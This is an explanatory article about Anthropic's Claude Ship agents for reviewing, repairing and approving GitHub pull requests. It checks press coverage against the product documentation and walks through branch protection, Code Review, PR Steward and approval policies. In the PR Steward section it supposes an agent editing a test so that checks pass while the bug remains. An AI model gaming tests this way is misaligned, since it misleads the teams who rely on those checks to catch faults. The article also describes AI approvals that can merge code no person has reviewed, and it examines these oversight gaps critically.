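# Claude Ship and AI Approval of AI-Written Code

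## How a code change gets approved, and what Claude Ship added

Claude Ship is a set of three AI agents that review, repair and approve proposed changes to software on GitHub, the service where many companies keep their code. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released it on 23 November 2026. If a team's written policy allows it, Claude can approve a change that would otherwise wait for one of the author's colleagues, even if Claude wrote the change. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Ship*, a news item for the German site KIberblick, called this the most delicate part of the product. In a picture caption in its release announcement, *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026), Anthropic cautions that Claude Ship "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues".

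How much such an approval matters depends on GitHub settings that existed long before Claude Ship. They are easiest to understand by following one small change.

### From a developer's machine to production

Suppose a developer at an online shop wants invoices to show dates in the customer's own format, which takes a four-line change. The shop keeps its code in a repository, a collection of files with a record of every past change. It builds the software its customers use from the main version of that code. The developer edits and tests a separate copy, uploads it to GitHub and opens a pull request, which is a set of code changes proposed for review before they join the main version.

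Opening the pull request starts CI (continuous integration), which automatically builds and tests each pull request. Say one test fails because it still expects the old date format. The developer corrects the test and uploads the new version, and CI runs again and passes. A colleague then reads the four lines and asks in a comment what happens to customers who never entered a country. The developer adds a default, and the colleague approves the change.

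An approval is a formal GitHub review in which the reviewer states that a change may be merged. The invoice change enters the main version of the code only in a separate step, when a person presses the merge button or a program merges it on someone's behalf. The shop's release process then deploys the new version to production, the servers that customers use.

Branch protection, the GitHub settings that determine what a change needs before it can be merged, ties approval to merging. The shop might require one approval and passing tests, in which case GitHub blocks the merge until it has both. If the shop has set no such rule, anyone with write access can merge the invoice change with no approval and failing tests. An automatic check that branch protection requires before a merge is called a required check. Developers can ignore the result of any other check. Anyone judging a team's use of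 AI approvals should therefore look at its branch protection first.

A rule that requires one approval doesn't specify who must give it. Repositories on GitHub can specify this in CODEOWNERS, a text file in which each line pairs a path with the people or teams responsible for it. For example, one line might assign everything in the folder `billing/` to the payments team. When a pull request changes a file in that folder, GitHub requests a review from the payments team. If branch protection also requires review from code owners, the pull request can't be merged until a member of that team approves it, even if someone outside the team already has.

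CODEOWNERS assigns owners by file path alone, so a corrected typo in `billing/` needs the same owner's approval as a rewritten refund calculation. Anthropic compared Claude Approvals, the agent that can approve changes, to "a smarter CODEOWNERS file" because its policy can also consider the size of a change, who opened it, or a model's assessment of its risk. CODEOWNERS is still important for teams that want a person's approval. In training material on its Claude Academy site, Anthropic advises these teams to require review from code owners, because GitHub can count a bot's approving review towards a required number of approvals.

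Large software teams add more stages around the same core. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the path of a typical change to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for having Claude write and run code. Before the pull request opens, Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reads the change in a fresh context. The pull request then goes through CI, a bug review by Claude and a separate security review, and unresolved findings from either review block the merge. A model sorts the change by risk and sets whether zero, one or two people must review it, though changes to some paths always need a person. A merge queue repeats the checks against the latest main version. After the merge, a new feature usually sits behind a flag, a switch that keeps it off for most users while Anthropic's employees try it. The team then releases it gradually to everyone else.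 If something breaks, the team turns the flag off or makes a revert, a later change that undoes the merged one.

Approval in that arrangement is one of six or seven layers of protection. The online shop has two, its tests and the colleague's review. If Claude replaces the colleague, the shop entrusts Claude with a much larger share of its protection than Anthropic's team does with the same setting.

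### Why review became the bottleneck

Having a second person read every change made sense when writing code was the slow part, but Anthropic's case for Claude Ship is that it no longer is. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which Anthropic published on 9 March 2026, gave the first figures behind that case. Code output per engineer had tripled in a year (a 200% increase), review had become a bottleneck, and many pull requests were only skimmed. Only 16% of the company's pull requests had been getting substantive review comments, and that share rose to 54% once Claude reviewed nearly all of them. The 16% doesn't prove neglect, since many small changes need no comment. But the company also described a one-line change to a production service, of a kind usually approved quickly, that would have broken the service's authentication. Claude flagged it before the merge, and the engineer said afterwards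 that they wouldn't have caught it alone.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The press has repeated this figure more than any other. The essay, which Fortune (2026) attributed to Marina Favaro and Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark, also reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity and not quality. The eightfold rise and the tripling reported in March cover different periods, so they need not conflict. The essay was oddly cautious about human review. It said review would become a bottleneck if people could not keep pace with Claude, although Anthropic had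 reported three months earlier that it already was one.

Wang reported that the number of changes landing each day in Anthropic's monorepo, the large repository that many of its projects share, rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. Reading 30,000 changes a day at five minutes each would take more than 300 people working eight-hour days. In Claude Code's repository, which is separate from the monorepo, Claude writes about 90% of the code.

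These are one company's figures about itself, and that company sells the remedy and uses coding agents far more heavily than most. The trade press has described the problem as general. In *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, Smith (2026) wrote that developers can now generate code far faster than their teams can review it. That will be true of only some teams. A team that opens fifteen pull requests a week may have slow reviews for reasons that no agent will fix, such as a single overworked senior developer. It can find out by measuring how long its pull requests wait for a person.

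Anthropic responded by no longer treating human review as the goal. Wang considers whether a person read the code an imprecise stand-in for the better question of what could go wrong with a change and which check would catch it. The Claude Code team aims for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, as long as reverts and incidents don't rise. Wang says code review also spreads knowledge of the code through the team. Approval by Claude can at best replace the search for faults, since the colleague who never opened the invoice change learned nothing from it about how invoices handle dates.

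### From automatic merging to automatic approval

Anthropic automated the merge before it automated the approval. *Bringing automated preview, review, and merge to Claude Code on desktop* describes two options that Anthropic had added to the Claude Code desktop app by 21 February 2026. One has Claude try to fix CI failures on a pull request, and the other has it attempt the merge once all checks pass. Claude could not set the conditions for merging, so if a repository required an approval, passing the tests was not enough.

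Code Review, the oldest of the three agents, followed on 9 March as a research preview for paying organisations. It looked for bugs and commented on them. Anthropic wrote at the time that approving pull requests was "still a human call", and told users in its documentation that findings neither approve nor block a pull request.

On 1 September, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that its AI assistant, Copilot, could submit approvals that count towards a repository's required number. The feature is in public preview and off by default, and administrators can restrict it to chosen file paths. If the author uploads new commits (saved changes) after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval, as it would a person's. Cornelißen presented Claude Ship as Anthropic catching up with GitHub on approval, which is right if only the dates are considered.

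Code Review left its preview stage in the autumn, most likely in October and no later than the middle of that month. Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation still had the research-preview label in late August. A pseudonymous blog post of 15 October, *Anthropic's code review push looks useful* (claudenews, 2026), discussed the words "generally available", though the blog is a weak source for anything but the date. Anthropic confirmed in November that Code Review was already generally available.

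Claude Ship arrived on 23 November, eight and a half months after the statement that approval was "still a human call". Anthropic gave the power to approve changes to this separate agent rather than to Code Review, and the agent uses it only where a team has written a policy permitting it.

### The three agents and who can use them

Code Review, which is generally available, looks for bugs in a pull request and posts its findings there. PR Steward, which is in beta, pushes fixes for those findings, failed checks and merge conflicts. Merge conflicts arise when two changes alter the same lines. Anthropic designed PR Steward not to approve or merge pull requests. Claude Approvals, also in beta, applies the team's approval policy and can post an approval when the policy allows it.

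Claude Approvals uses the two GitHub mechanisms that the invoice change passed. It adds a check to the pull request, and the check's title shows what is still missing, such as one of two required approvals. It can also post an approving review if the policy permits. According to the product's documentation, Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the check blocks a merge only if the team makes it a required check on GitHub. The policy also cannot read CI results, so tests have to remain a separate required check. If a team adds the policy file but doesn't change its branch protection, it may get a comment on each pull request but very little control over merges.

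The product comes with Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic's *Claude Ship* product page. Claude Approvals works on github.com, including GitHub Enterprise Cloud, but not on GitLab or self-hosted GitHub servers. Anthropic also excludes organisations that have turned on Zero Data Retention, use its configuration for HIPAA (the American health privacy law), or manage their own encryption keys. Organisations with settings for FERPA (the American law on student records) or Access Transparency cannot start Claude Approvals. Eligible Enterprise customers can claim at least $10,000 in credits until 15 January 2027 and must spend them within 30 days of the claim. That is enough for a trial, but 30 days is a short time to see whether approved changes cause problems later.

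A single developer can try part of this without an administrator. The `/ship` command in Claude Code opens a pull request in the developer's name, has Claude review it, fixes the issues the review finds and monitors the pull request for up to seven days. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) divides the work after a pull request opens into finding issues, addressing them and deciding whether to merge, and says such commands can partly automate the first two. Branch protection and, if the team has one, the policy file still govern the decision to merge.

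### Approving a change and approving an action

Claude Code users also approve individual actions while Claude works, which is easy to confuse with approving a pull request. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in Manual mode, Claude Code stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Suppose the shop's developer asks Claude to write the invoice change, and partway through, Claude tries to run a command that deletes a folder of temporary files. If the developer says yes, that covers only that one action on that one machine. GitHub gets no record of it, and colleagues don't need to know about it, whereas approving the pull request concerns the finished code and everyone who will use it.

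A bad command does its damage as soon as it runs, but a bad change doesn't harm customers until someone merges and releases it, so the team has until then to notice the problem. Teams set rules for single actions in Claude Code's permission settings, which they can store with their code and share among their developers, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. They set rules for changes separately, through branch protection and the approval policy, so making one set of rules stricter does not tighten the other.

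Claude Code's auto mode and approval policies both use the term "classifier", but with different meanings. In auto mode, it is a second model that reviews actions in place of the user. In an approval policy, it is a question about a change, written in ordinary language, that a model answers and a rule can use. Auto mode has been the built-in default for terminal and VS Code sessions since Claude Code version 2.1.283. A developer who keeps that default, in a repository whose policy lets Claude approve changes, can ask for the invoice change and see it approved without anyone reviewing Claude's actions or the change itself.

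## What Decrypt, Tom's Guide and ITPro reported, checked against the documentation

Many people deciding on Claude Ship probably first read about it in a headline on 24 November, the day after its release. Jose Antonio Lanz of Decrypt, a cryptocurrency and technology site, led with Claude's ability to write, review and approve "its own code", and added that teams decide when a human checks. Caswell (2026), in *Claude can now write, review and approve its own code*, made the same claim to Tom's Guide's general readers and called it "a big deal". The article's summary line recommended Claude Ship even to people "just starting out".

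In *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, written for IT professionals at ITPro, Kobie (2026) put Anthropic's warning about missed bugs in the headline. The line below it described tools that let Anthropic's agents "automatically approve changes" but didn't mention a policy. In *Good news for AI coders*, at TechRadar, Hale (2026) went further than the others and wrote that Claude Ship could "ship code fixes all on its own". One newspaper's version of a Reuters story suggested that Claude Ship doesn't approve anything.

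Anthropic's announcement and documentation support some of these claims better than others:

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude can write and review its own code | True as stated | Code Review checks Claude's changes wherever a team has turned it on |
| Claude can approve its own code | True only under a policy that allows it | Somebody has to write that permission into the policy file |
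| Agents "automatically approve changes" | True only under a policy that allows it | The same permission applies |
| Teams decide when a human checks | True only if GitHub's settings back the policy | The policy can't block a merge by itself |
| Claude Ship suits people "just starting out" | Misleading | Claude Approvals needs a Team or Enterprise plan |
| Claude Ship can "ship code fixes all on its own" | Misleading | An approval doesn't merge or release anything |
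| Claude Ship is designed not to approve or merge | Misleading | Anthropic said this only of PR Steward |

### What "approve its own code" means

Claude's approval of code was the only new part in November. Claude already wrote and reviewed most of Anthropic's code. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, calls it the "primary creator and reviewer". GitHub's Copilot had already been able to approve pull requests for twelve weeks. Every Copilot review now includes an opinion on whether the pull request is ready to approve, but administrators decide separately whether Copilot can approve pull requests itself.

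According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Approvals reads the policy, finds the rules that apply to the change, takes the strictest and counts the approvals. Its approval isn't in itself a judgement that the code is good. A team can write a rule that lets Claude approve only if Code Review passes, or only if a model judges the risk to be low. Without such a condition, a rule that lets Claude approve doesn't start a review, and Anthropic cautions that Claude can then approve a change "that nothing has reviewed".

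Suppose the online shop lets Claude approve every change in its folder of invoice templates and sets no other condition. Claude's approval of the new date format would then show only that the four lines were in that folder. Caswell's headline, which puts "review" before "approve", implies a check that this shop wouldn't have.

The words "its own" are also slightly inaccurate. Policy rules apply to files and to facts about a pull request, such as the branch it targets, so the same rule can let Claude approve a change that a person wrote. Rules can also depend on who opened the pull request, but this doesn't reliably identify Claude's code for teams that want stricter rules for it, because the `/ship` command opens pull requests in the developer's name.

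The approvals in the headlines don't happen by default. The first example policy in Anthropic's documentation requires two people to approve every change and doesn't let Claude approve. It also runs in observe mode, in which Claude Approvals reports what the outcome would be under the policy but approves nothing.

### Who decides when a human checks

Lanz's qualification agrees with Anthropic's announcement, which promised that teams would still decide which changes need a person. In practice, one developer can make that decision. Anthropic says that once an organisation has met the setup requirements, anyone who can merge a policy file into the repository's default branch (normally the main version of the code) can turn on Claude Approvals.

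An Owner of the company's Claude account can turn the agent off for the whole organisation, and it stays off even if somebody merges a policy file later. If developers can merge freely, a manager who hasn't done this may hear of the decision to use the agent only after it has taken effect. It helps to know who can merge that file before asking what the team has decided.

"A human checks" can also mean that the author of the change checks it, since authors can count as the person the policy requires unless the team excludes them. If the shop requires one person on each change, the developer who asked Claude for the new date format may satisfy the rule without any colleague opening the pull request.

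### Whether Claude Ship can ship anything

Developers use "ship" to mean releasing software to its users, but no agent in Claude Ship does that. PR Steward's fixes stay in the pull request, and after Claude approves a change, a person or an automatic step still has to merge and release it.

A team can build something close to what Hale described. Anthropic acknowledges that if a team's policy requires no people, a pull request written by a bot can merge before anyone has looked at it. The team's GitHub rules must also accept the result. Hale's headline presents this outcome as a feature of the product, but it depends on several decisions by the user. Anthropic invited that reading, though, by naming the product Claude Ship and saying its goal was to "ship code as fast as teams write it".

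Kobie's "hands the reins to agents" is fairer, but it leaves out the gradual start that Anthropic recommends. Anthropic's product page advises teams to begin with Code Review on one repository, then add PR Steward in Manual mode, where it starts work only after a developer comments `@claude steward`. Teams add Claude Approvals last, in observe mode, and enforce the policy once Claude's decisions match their reviewers'. A developer can stop PR Steward with a comment, and after every push PR Steward posts what it changed and how to undo the change. A team can ignore this advice, so a buyer should ask which mode each agent is in.

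*Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026), published on the security news site Help Net Security, was more careful. It described each agent separately and made clear that Claude approves only what a team's policy permits. The word "seat" in the headline could confuse anyone who then reads a policy file, where a seat is a place that a person must fill and Claude's permission to approve is a separate setting.

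Pogorelec also retold an example Anthropic had given from its own work. A customer had misread documentation that implied an administrator's key could retrieve usage data for the Pro and Team plans. A product manager asked Claude Tag, another Anthropic product, whether a fix was under way, and Claude Tag opened a pull request to correct the text. Code Review found no reason to block the change, a documentation reviewer approved it, and it passed Claude Approvals and was merged the same evening.

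Claude wrote and reviewed this change, so the example supports much of what Lanz and Caswell claimed. But the change only corrected documentation, where a mistake can mislead customers but can't take down a service, and it also went through checks other than Claude's. The customers Anthropic quotes also make limited claims. On the product page, an engineering director at the Canadian telecoms company TELUS praises all three agents and adds, "We keep a human in the loop". An executive at Carvana, which sells used cars online, discusses only a pilot of PR Steward. Anthropic chose these examples to sell the product, and none of them describes Claude approving changes to running software with no person involved.

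Caswell's recommendation to beginners needs the most correction. Few beginners will have the Team or Enterprise plan that Claude Approvals requires. A beginner working alone can usually merge a change without approval, so an agent that grants approvals would save no time. The `/ship` command is more relevant to them, though they still have to judge whether its fixes make sense.

### Why a Reuters story seemed to contradict the others

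The apparent contradiction came from a newspaper's edit. Reuters' *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to help developers ship code faster* (2026) is a short list of points, which the Bangladeshi site bdnews24 published in full. One point describes how PR Steward handles failed checks, conflicts and reviewers' comments. The next describes "the tool", meaning PR Steward, as an aid to developers that is meant "not to approve or merge code changes on its own". The point after that explains that Claude Approvals can approve routine changes if a team's rules allow it.

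The Deccan Chronicle, an Indian newspaper, ran the same Reuters story but repeated the sentence about "the tool" at the top, directly under the headline about Claude Ship, where it seems to describe the whole product. Anyone who read only the top of the page would have concluded that Claude Ship can't approve changes, but Caswell reported the same day that it can. The sentence also appeared in its original place in the body of the story, after the point about PR Steward.

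Reuters had already changed Anthropic's sentence slightly. Anthropic wrote that PR Steward "is designed not to approve or merge pull requests". Reuters added "on its own", which could suggest that PR Steward might approve a change if asked. Pogorelec removed "designed" and wrote that PR Steward does not approve or merge pull requests.

That difference matters because "designed not to" describes Anthropic's intent and isn't a guarantee. On its product page, Anthropic follows its version of the sentence with advice to use branch protection to require the approvals a team wants before merging. A team that needs to be certain should therefore rely on GitHub to block the merge and treat PR Steward's design as a second safeguard.

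### What Anthropic's warning tells a buyer

Kobie quoted the warning accurately, but it is easy to miss in Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic put it in the alternative text for the first picture, just below the introduction to the three agents. Screen readers read this text aloud, and browsers display it if the picture fails to load. Alternative text usually describes what a picture shows, so the words may well appear in the picture too. The paragraphs that explain what each agent does don't repeat the warning, and neither do the descriptions of the agents on the product page.

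The warning is worded generally, though the headline might suggest that Anthropic had admitted to a particular defect. The company attaches similar warnings to other AI features, such as the assistant on its documentation site, which has a notice that its answers may contain mistakes. Any human reviewer could also miss a bug, including the colleague who read the shop's invoice change.

The warning leaves out most of what someone would need to decide whether to allow approvals. It gives no rate of missed bugs, and it doesn't distinguish minor bugs, such as a misspelt label, from serious ones, such as a security hole in the login system. It also covers only bugs that Claude overlooks. PR Steward edits code, so it could introduce new ones. And if a team's policy lets Claude approve changes that no person or agent has reviewed, a bug can get through without any agent having overlooked it.

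Anthropic gives firmer advice for a related product, Claude Security, which scans code for serious vulnerabilities and proposes patches to fix them. On the *Claude Security* page of its product site, Anthropic warns that Claude can make mistakes and tells users to "always review proposed patches before applying them", especially for critical systems. On a page of the same name on its main website, the company promises that the fixes "aren't changes that ship on their own" and that humans stay in the decision loop.

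The warning for Claude Ship has no such instruction. It could hardly include one, since a team that lets Claude approve changes has decided that a person need not review them all. This makes Kobie's choice of headline easier to defend, because a general caution about missed bugs deserves more attention when Claude's approval can replace a colleague's review.

Anthropic's documentation has a more useful warning, under the heading "Merges without human review". The company says that a change can merge when only its author has looked at it, and lists settings that allow this. A buyer can check those settings in the policy file and in GitHub's rules before the first approval. No headline on 24 November mentioned the warning.

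## How Claude reviews and repairs a pull request

A policy can require a change to pass Code Review before Claude approves it, in which case the approval is only as reliable as the review. An Owner of the company's Claude account turns Code Review on and chooses which repositories it covers. According to Anthropic's documentation, the Owner also sets whether reviews in each repository start when a pull request opens, after every push (an upload of new commits), or only when somebody comments `@claude review`. The comment works under all three settings, even on draft pull requests.

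### How Code Review arrives at a finding

Several agents on Anthropic's servers read the changed lines and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. Anthropic lists logic errors, security vulnerabilities, broken edge cases and regressions (things that worked before the change but no longer do). Larger and more complex pull requests get more agents, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code*, which covered the research preview in March. The article also quotes an AI researcher, Nir Zabari, who complained that Anthropic hadn't said what each agent concentrates on. Without that information, it's hard to predict which bugs Code Review will catch in a particular codebase.

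Agents that look for bugs will also flag some that aren't there, so a verification step checks each finding against how the code behaves and discards those that fail the check. Anthropic calls this step adversarial, which suggests that the verifier tries to disprove each finding. Wang says that on the Claude Code team, several verifiers vote on each finding. Verification reduces false alarms, but it can't catch a bug that every agent missed, and it may occasionally discard a real one.

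Code Review then merges duplicates, ranks the remaining findings and posts them as comments on the relevant lines. Each comment explains the problem, what triggers it and how to fix it, according to Anthropic's product page, and the reader can open a longer explanation of how Claude checked the finding. A finding marked Important is a bug that the team should fix before merging. One marked Nit is a minor issue that is worth fixing but shouldn't hold up the merge, and one marked Pre-existing is a bug that was in the code before the pull request.

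Claude finds pre-existing bugs by reading beyond the change. Anthropic described one such bug when it launched Code Review in March. The bug was in code that the pull request happened to touch, and a person checking only the changes would have had little reason to look for it.

Code Review looks for bugs that would break production. Unless a team asks for more, it doesn't report untidy formatting or missing tests. In the version that Anthropic documented in August, its check on the pull request always ended with a neutral result, so it couldn't block a merge. A team could still block merges by having its own CI read the number of Important findings and fail if there were any.

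The check also ended with a neutral result when a review failed or timed out, and Code Review didn't try again unless someone requested it or pushed new commits with a setting that triggered a review. It skipped reviews once the organisation reached its monthly spending cap. If a pull request has no findings from Claude, Claude may not have finished reviewing it. The check's title or a comment about the spending cap shows whether that happened.

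### The Retry-After bug

Anthropic's main example of a finding is a bug in the file `src/api/retry.ts`. 新智元's *Claude能自己批代码了！8个月前还说那是人的事* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet, explains the bug. The code sets how long a program waits before repeating a request that a server has turned away. A busy server can specify the wait in a Retry-After header, a line of information attached to its reply. HTTP, the protocol that web programs use to communicate, allows this header to contain either a number of seconds or a date and time, but the developer's code handled only the number.

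| The server sends | The code reads | The program waits |
|---|---|---|
| `Retry-After: 120` | 120 | Two minutes |
| `Retry-After: Wed, 25 Nov 2026 10:00:00 GMT` | No valid number | No time at all |

Because the program doesn't wait, it repeats the request at once, gets the same reply and tries again. 新智元 writes that this can bring a server down within seconds. That depends on how many copies of the program are running and whether anything limits the retries. Suppose the code runs in the browsers of 1,000 of the online shop's customers, and the server takes a twentieth of a second to reject each request. Without the wait, the already overloaded server would receive about 20,000 repeated requests a second, compared with about eight if every browser waited two minutes.

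The faulty line looks correct, and a test that used the value `120` would pass. A reviewer has to know that HTTP also allows dates to suspect a problem, and has to open other files to confirm it. An earlier function might already turn dates into seconds, the code that does the waiting might enforce a minimum, or the program might give up after three attempts. Any of these would make the finding wrong or much less serious. According to 新智元, Code Review went through the related files before it reported the bug, and it listed its evidence in the comment.

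The repository may not show whether this server ever sends a date in its Retry-After header. 新智元 writes that AI is good at finding bugs that can be traced through the code, but tends to miss undocumented problems between services in large, old systems. The article attributes this claim to the experience of veteran programmers and gives no data. The Retry-After bug is traceable, since a reviewer could find it with only the code and a public standard. Anthropic chose the example, so it doesn't show how often Code Review produces findings this good.

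A similar bug can deserve a much lower rank. Anthropic's documentation includes a sample results table with a Nit for a function that silently returns zero when it can't read an expiry time. That zero might only log a user out early, whereas a waiting time of zero can flood a server. To rank either bug correctly, Claude has to work out what the rest of the program does with the zero.

### Review levels and the REVIEW.md file

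Teams can choose a Quick, Standard or Deep review for each repository. 新智元 describes Quick as faster, cheaper and suited to small internal tools, Standard as the level for everyday projects, and Deep as the most thorough, meant for core services. A team that keeps all its code in one repository therefore has to use the same level for its help pages and its refund calculations. Anyone who relies on a rule that lets Claude approve after a passed review needs to know which level produced the pass.

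Teams can adjust what Code Review flags with REVIEW.md, a text file of instructions at the top level of the repository. Code Review gives its contents to every agent as the instructions with the highest priority. Anthropic suggests using the file to redefine what counts as Important, limit the number of Nits, exclude certain files, add checks specific to the repository, or demand stronger evidence for some kinds of finding. The online shop might add this:

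```markdown
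## Always check
- Invoice dates have a default for customers with no country

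## Do not report
- Anything under `src/generated/`
```

The first instruction would have Claude ask what the shop's reviewer asked about the invoice change. The second would save time if another program generates those files, but Claude would also not report a bug that someone introduced by editing one by hand. A team's REVIEW.md is worth reading before trusting its clean reviews, because the file can narrow a review as well as sharpen it. Anthropic also advises keeping the file short, since a long one weakens the most important instructions.

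Code Review also reads CLAUDE.md, which holds Claude's general instructions for the project. By default, Code Review reports new violations of these instructions as Nits. It also flags anything in the file that a pull request makes out of date. 新智元 recommends adding a rule to CLAUDE.md whenever reviews have caught the same mistake twice.

### How PR Steward repairs a pull request

Code Review reports problems but does not fix them. In the August version, replying to a finding had no effect, and the developer had to correct the code and push it. PR Steward can now make and push the corrections in Anthropic's cloud while the developer works on something else.

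PR Steward starts on its own unless the team keeps it in Manual mode, where it waits for `@claude steward`. The label `claude-pr-steward-watching` marks a pull request it is looking after, and according to 新智元, removing the label stops it. It works on failed checks, merge conflicts, and review feedback from Code Review, another tool or a colleague. It also keeps the pull request up to date as the main version changes.

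In Anthropic's example, PR Steward responded to the Retry-After finding in pull request 481 by adding code to read the date and writing a test for that case. It pushed both as one commit. All four checks then passed, and Code Review reported no further findings. A reviewer might still ask how the code handles a date that has already passed. Subtracting the current time would give a negative wait, which many timers treat as zero, so a server with a slow clock could bring the original bug back.

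A developer who dislikes a repair can undo it by following the instructions in PR Steward's comment on that push, redirect the agent by commenting `@claude` with an instruction, or stop it with `@claude stop`. Stopping it is useful when automated changes go on too long. In a case from Anthropic retold by 新智元, AI reviewed an AI-written pull request through more than 50 rounds of changes overnight before the author stepped in. Teams can make this less likely by instructing the reviewer in REVIEW.md to report only Important findings after the first review.

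Code Review's trigger setting determines whether it checks these repairs. According to the August documentation, if a repository were set to one review per pull request and PR Steward pushed a fix after that review, Code Review would not check the fix unless somebody asked it to. Reviewing after every push would include the fixes, but it costs more.

A developer who has time to read only part of a PR Steward push should start with the changes to tests. Correcting the outdated test was right in the invoice change, but in another pull request the same kind of failure could mean that the new code is wrong. An agent whose job is to get checks passing could change the test instead of fixing the code, and the check would then pass with the bug still in place.

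According to 新智元, PR Steward can't delete a check to make the tests pass and then approve its own work, because it leaves approving and merging to others. This separates the repair from the approval, but it doesn't stop PR Steward from weakening a test. It also doesn't guarantee that a person will look at the repair, because, if the policy allows it, Claude Approvals can approve a pull request that PR Steward has repaired.

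### What `/ship` does, in order

Developers can get similar help from commands in Claude Code. The commands have names much like those of the agents but run in the developer's own session:

| Command or agent | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `/code-review` | Developer's session | Looks for bugs, and fixes them if the developer adds `--fix` |
| `/ship` | Developer's session | Opens a pull request, reviews it, fixes problems and watches it |
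| `/steward` | Developer's session | Looks after a pull request that is already open |
| Code Review | Anthropic's cloud | Posts findings on the team's pull requests |
| PR Steward | Anthropic's cloud | Pushes fixes to the team's pull requests |

Suppose the shop's developer has finished the invoice change and types `/ship`. Claude Code first commits the pending changes and creates a branch (a separate line of work) if there isn't one yet. The commit includes every changed file except those that Git, the version-control program, is set to ignore. Osmani warns that this sometimes surprises people, because an unfinished experiment in another file is committed too, and he advises running `git status` first to see what has changed. Claude Code announces the commit before making it, and the developer can press Esc to cancel.

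`/ship` refuses to commit changes to the following files, so the developer has to commit them by hand:

- files whose names look like secrets, such as passwords or access keys
- `CLAUDE.md` and `REVIEW.md`
- anything in the `.claude/` folder, which includes the approval policy
- anything in the `.github/` folder, which often holds the CI configuration

In a public repository, Claude doesn't commit pending changes. If a pull request is already open, it won't include those changes until the developer commits them.

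These refusals stop a developer from accidentally publishing a key file or changing the team's rules. However, the check for secrets relies on the file's name, so a password typed into an ordinary code file could still get through. Besides `.github/`, GitHub accepts a CODEOWNERS file in the repository's top level or `docs/` folder, and Osmani's list doesn't name those locations. A team that keeps the file in either place should test whether `/ship` commits changes to it.

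Claude Code next pushes the commit and opens the pull request under the developer's name. Then it runs `/code-review`, unless Code Review has already reviewed that commit, and fixes the findings it considers valid. This local review reads CLAUDE.md but not REVIEW.md, so the shop's instruction about customers with no country would have no effect at this stage unless the team had also put it in CLAUDE.md.

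The developer can ask for a more thorough review by typing `/ship high`. A low-effort review includes only the highest-confidence findings, while higher levels include more findings, some of them less certain. `/code-review` reuses the last level the developer typed, even if that was in an earlier session. Someone who chose low effort for a spelling correction should therefore choose a higher level before reviewing a refund calculation.

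Finally, Claude Code watches the pull request for up to seven days and works on failed checks, conflicts and review comments. It stops earlier if someone merges or closes the pull request, or if the developer types `/ship stop`. By default it reads comments only from the developer, people with write access and Anthropic's own GitHub app, so a stranger's comment can't direct the work. The developer can add another bot by name, and Claude then treats that bot's comments as claims to check against the code.

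For a pull request that is already open, `/steward` offers the same kind of help without the opening steps.

### Where Claude judges Claude's findings

The phrase "judges as valid" in Osmani's description of the review step means that Claude not only looks for bugs but also decides which of the reported bugs are real. If Claude also wrote the invoice change, the developer may reach the end of that step without having written the code, looked for bugs in it or assessed the reported ones.

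Somebody has to decide whether to act on each finding, because a review can be wrong even after verification. If Claude obeyed every finding, it would sometimes add code for problems that don't exist. Rejecting a correct finding is the greater danger. Suppose the local review reports the Retry-After bug, and Claude leaves the line alone because it concludes that the server has always sent seconds. Claude can't tell from the code whether that is safe, but a developer who has worked with the server might know that it sends dates during planned maintenance.

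Colleagues may also never learn that Claude rejected something. When a developer runs `/code-review` directly, the findings appear only in that developer's session unless they add `--comment`, which posts them to the pull request. When Code Review makes the same finding on GitHub, everyone on the team can see it and ask why the line hasn't changed. Once Claude has worked through the findings from a local review, the Claude Code desktop app marks each one as fixed, skipped or needing no change. The developer should read the last two groups, since they contain findings Claude decided not to act on.

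A team that wants a person to make this decision can have developers run `/code-review` without `--fix` and read the results before they type `/ship`. Osmani recommends running it a few times anyway, to learn what it catches and where it goes wrong.

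## How to write the policy that lets Claude approve

After Code Review and PR Steward have finished with a pull request, somebody still has to approve it. In many teams, the only rule about who approves is a GitHub setting that requires one approval on every change. In *Claude Approvals: Should AI Approve Your Pull Requests?*, the developer and blogger Mawer (2026) says the interesting part of the new agent is that it makes a team write down which people must approve which changes. The team does this in the approval policy, a file called `.claude/approvals.yml` written in YAML, a plain-text format for settings.

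### From changed files to a decision

Anthropic's documentation describes the same procedure for every pull request that Claude Approvals evaluates:

1. It reads the policy on the repository's default branch.
2. It finds every rule that applies to the changed files.
3. It takes the strictest verdict among those rules.
4. It counts the people who have approved, plus the author if the policy allows that.
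5. It posts a check and a comment with its reasons. If the policy permits, it also posts an approving review.

Claude Approvals reads the policy from the default branch, so it applies the old policy to a pull request that edits the policy, and the new version takes effect only after the merge. This prevents a developer from loosening a rule and benefiting from the change in the same pull request. KBY Technologies (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Ship Can Now Approve Pull Requests*, advised teams to make sure this can't happen. However, a team can't try out a new rule on a branch before merging it, which is one reason to begin in observe mode.

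The strictest verdict applies to the whole pull request. Claude approves only if a rule allows it and all other matching rules do too, as Cornelißen explained, and it doesn't approve files that no rule covers. A team can therefore stop Claude from approving changes to a folder by leaving the folder out of the policy. Sensitive folders should still have their own rule, because only a rule can set how many people must approve.

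### The parts of a rule

| Part | What it sets |
|---|---|
| `purpose` | Why the rule exists, for people who read the policy |
| `paths` | Which files the rule covers (`**` means every file) |
| `verdict` | What Claude may do and how many people must approve |
| `if` | A condition that has to hold for the rule to apply |
| `override` | A different verdict for changes that meet a condition |
| `advisory` | Reviews that should run without deciding the outcome |

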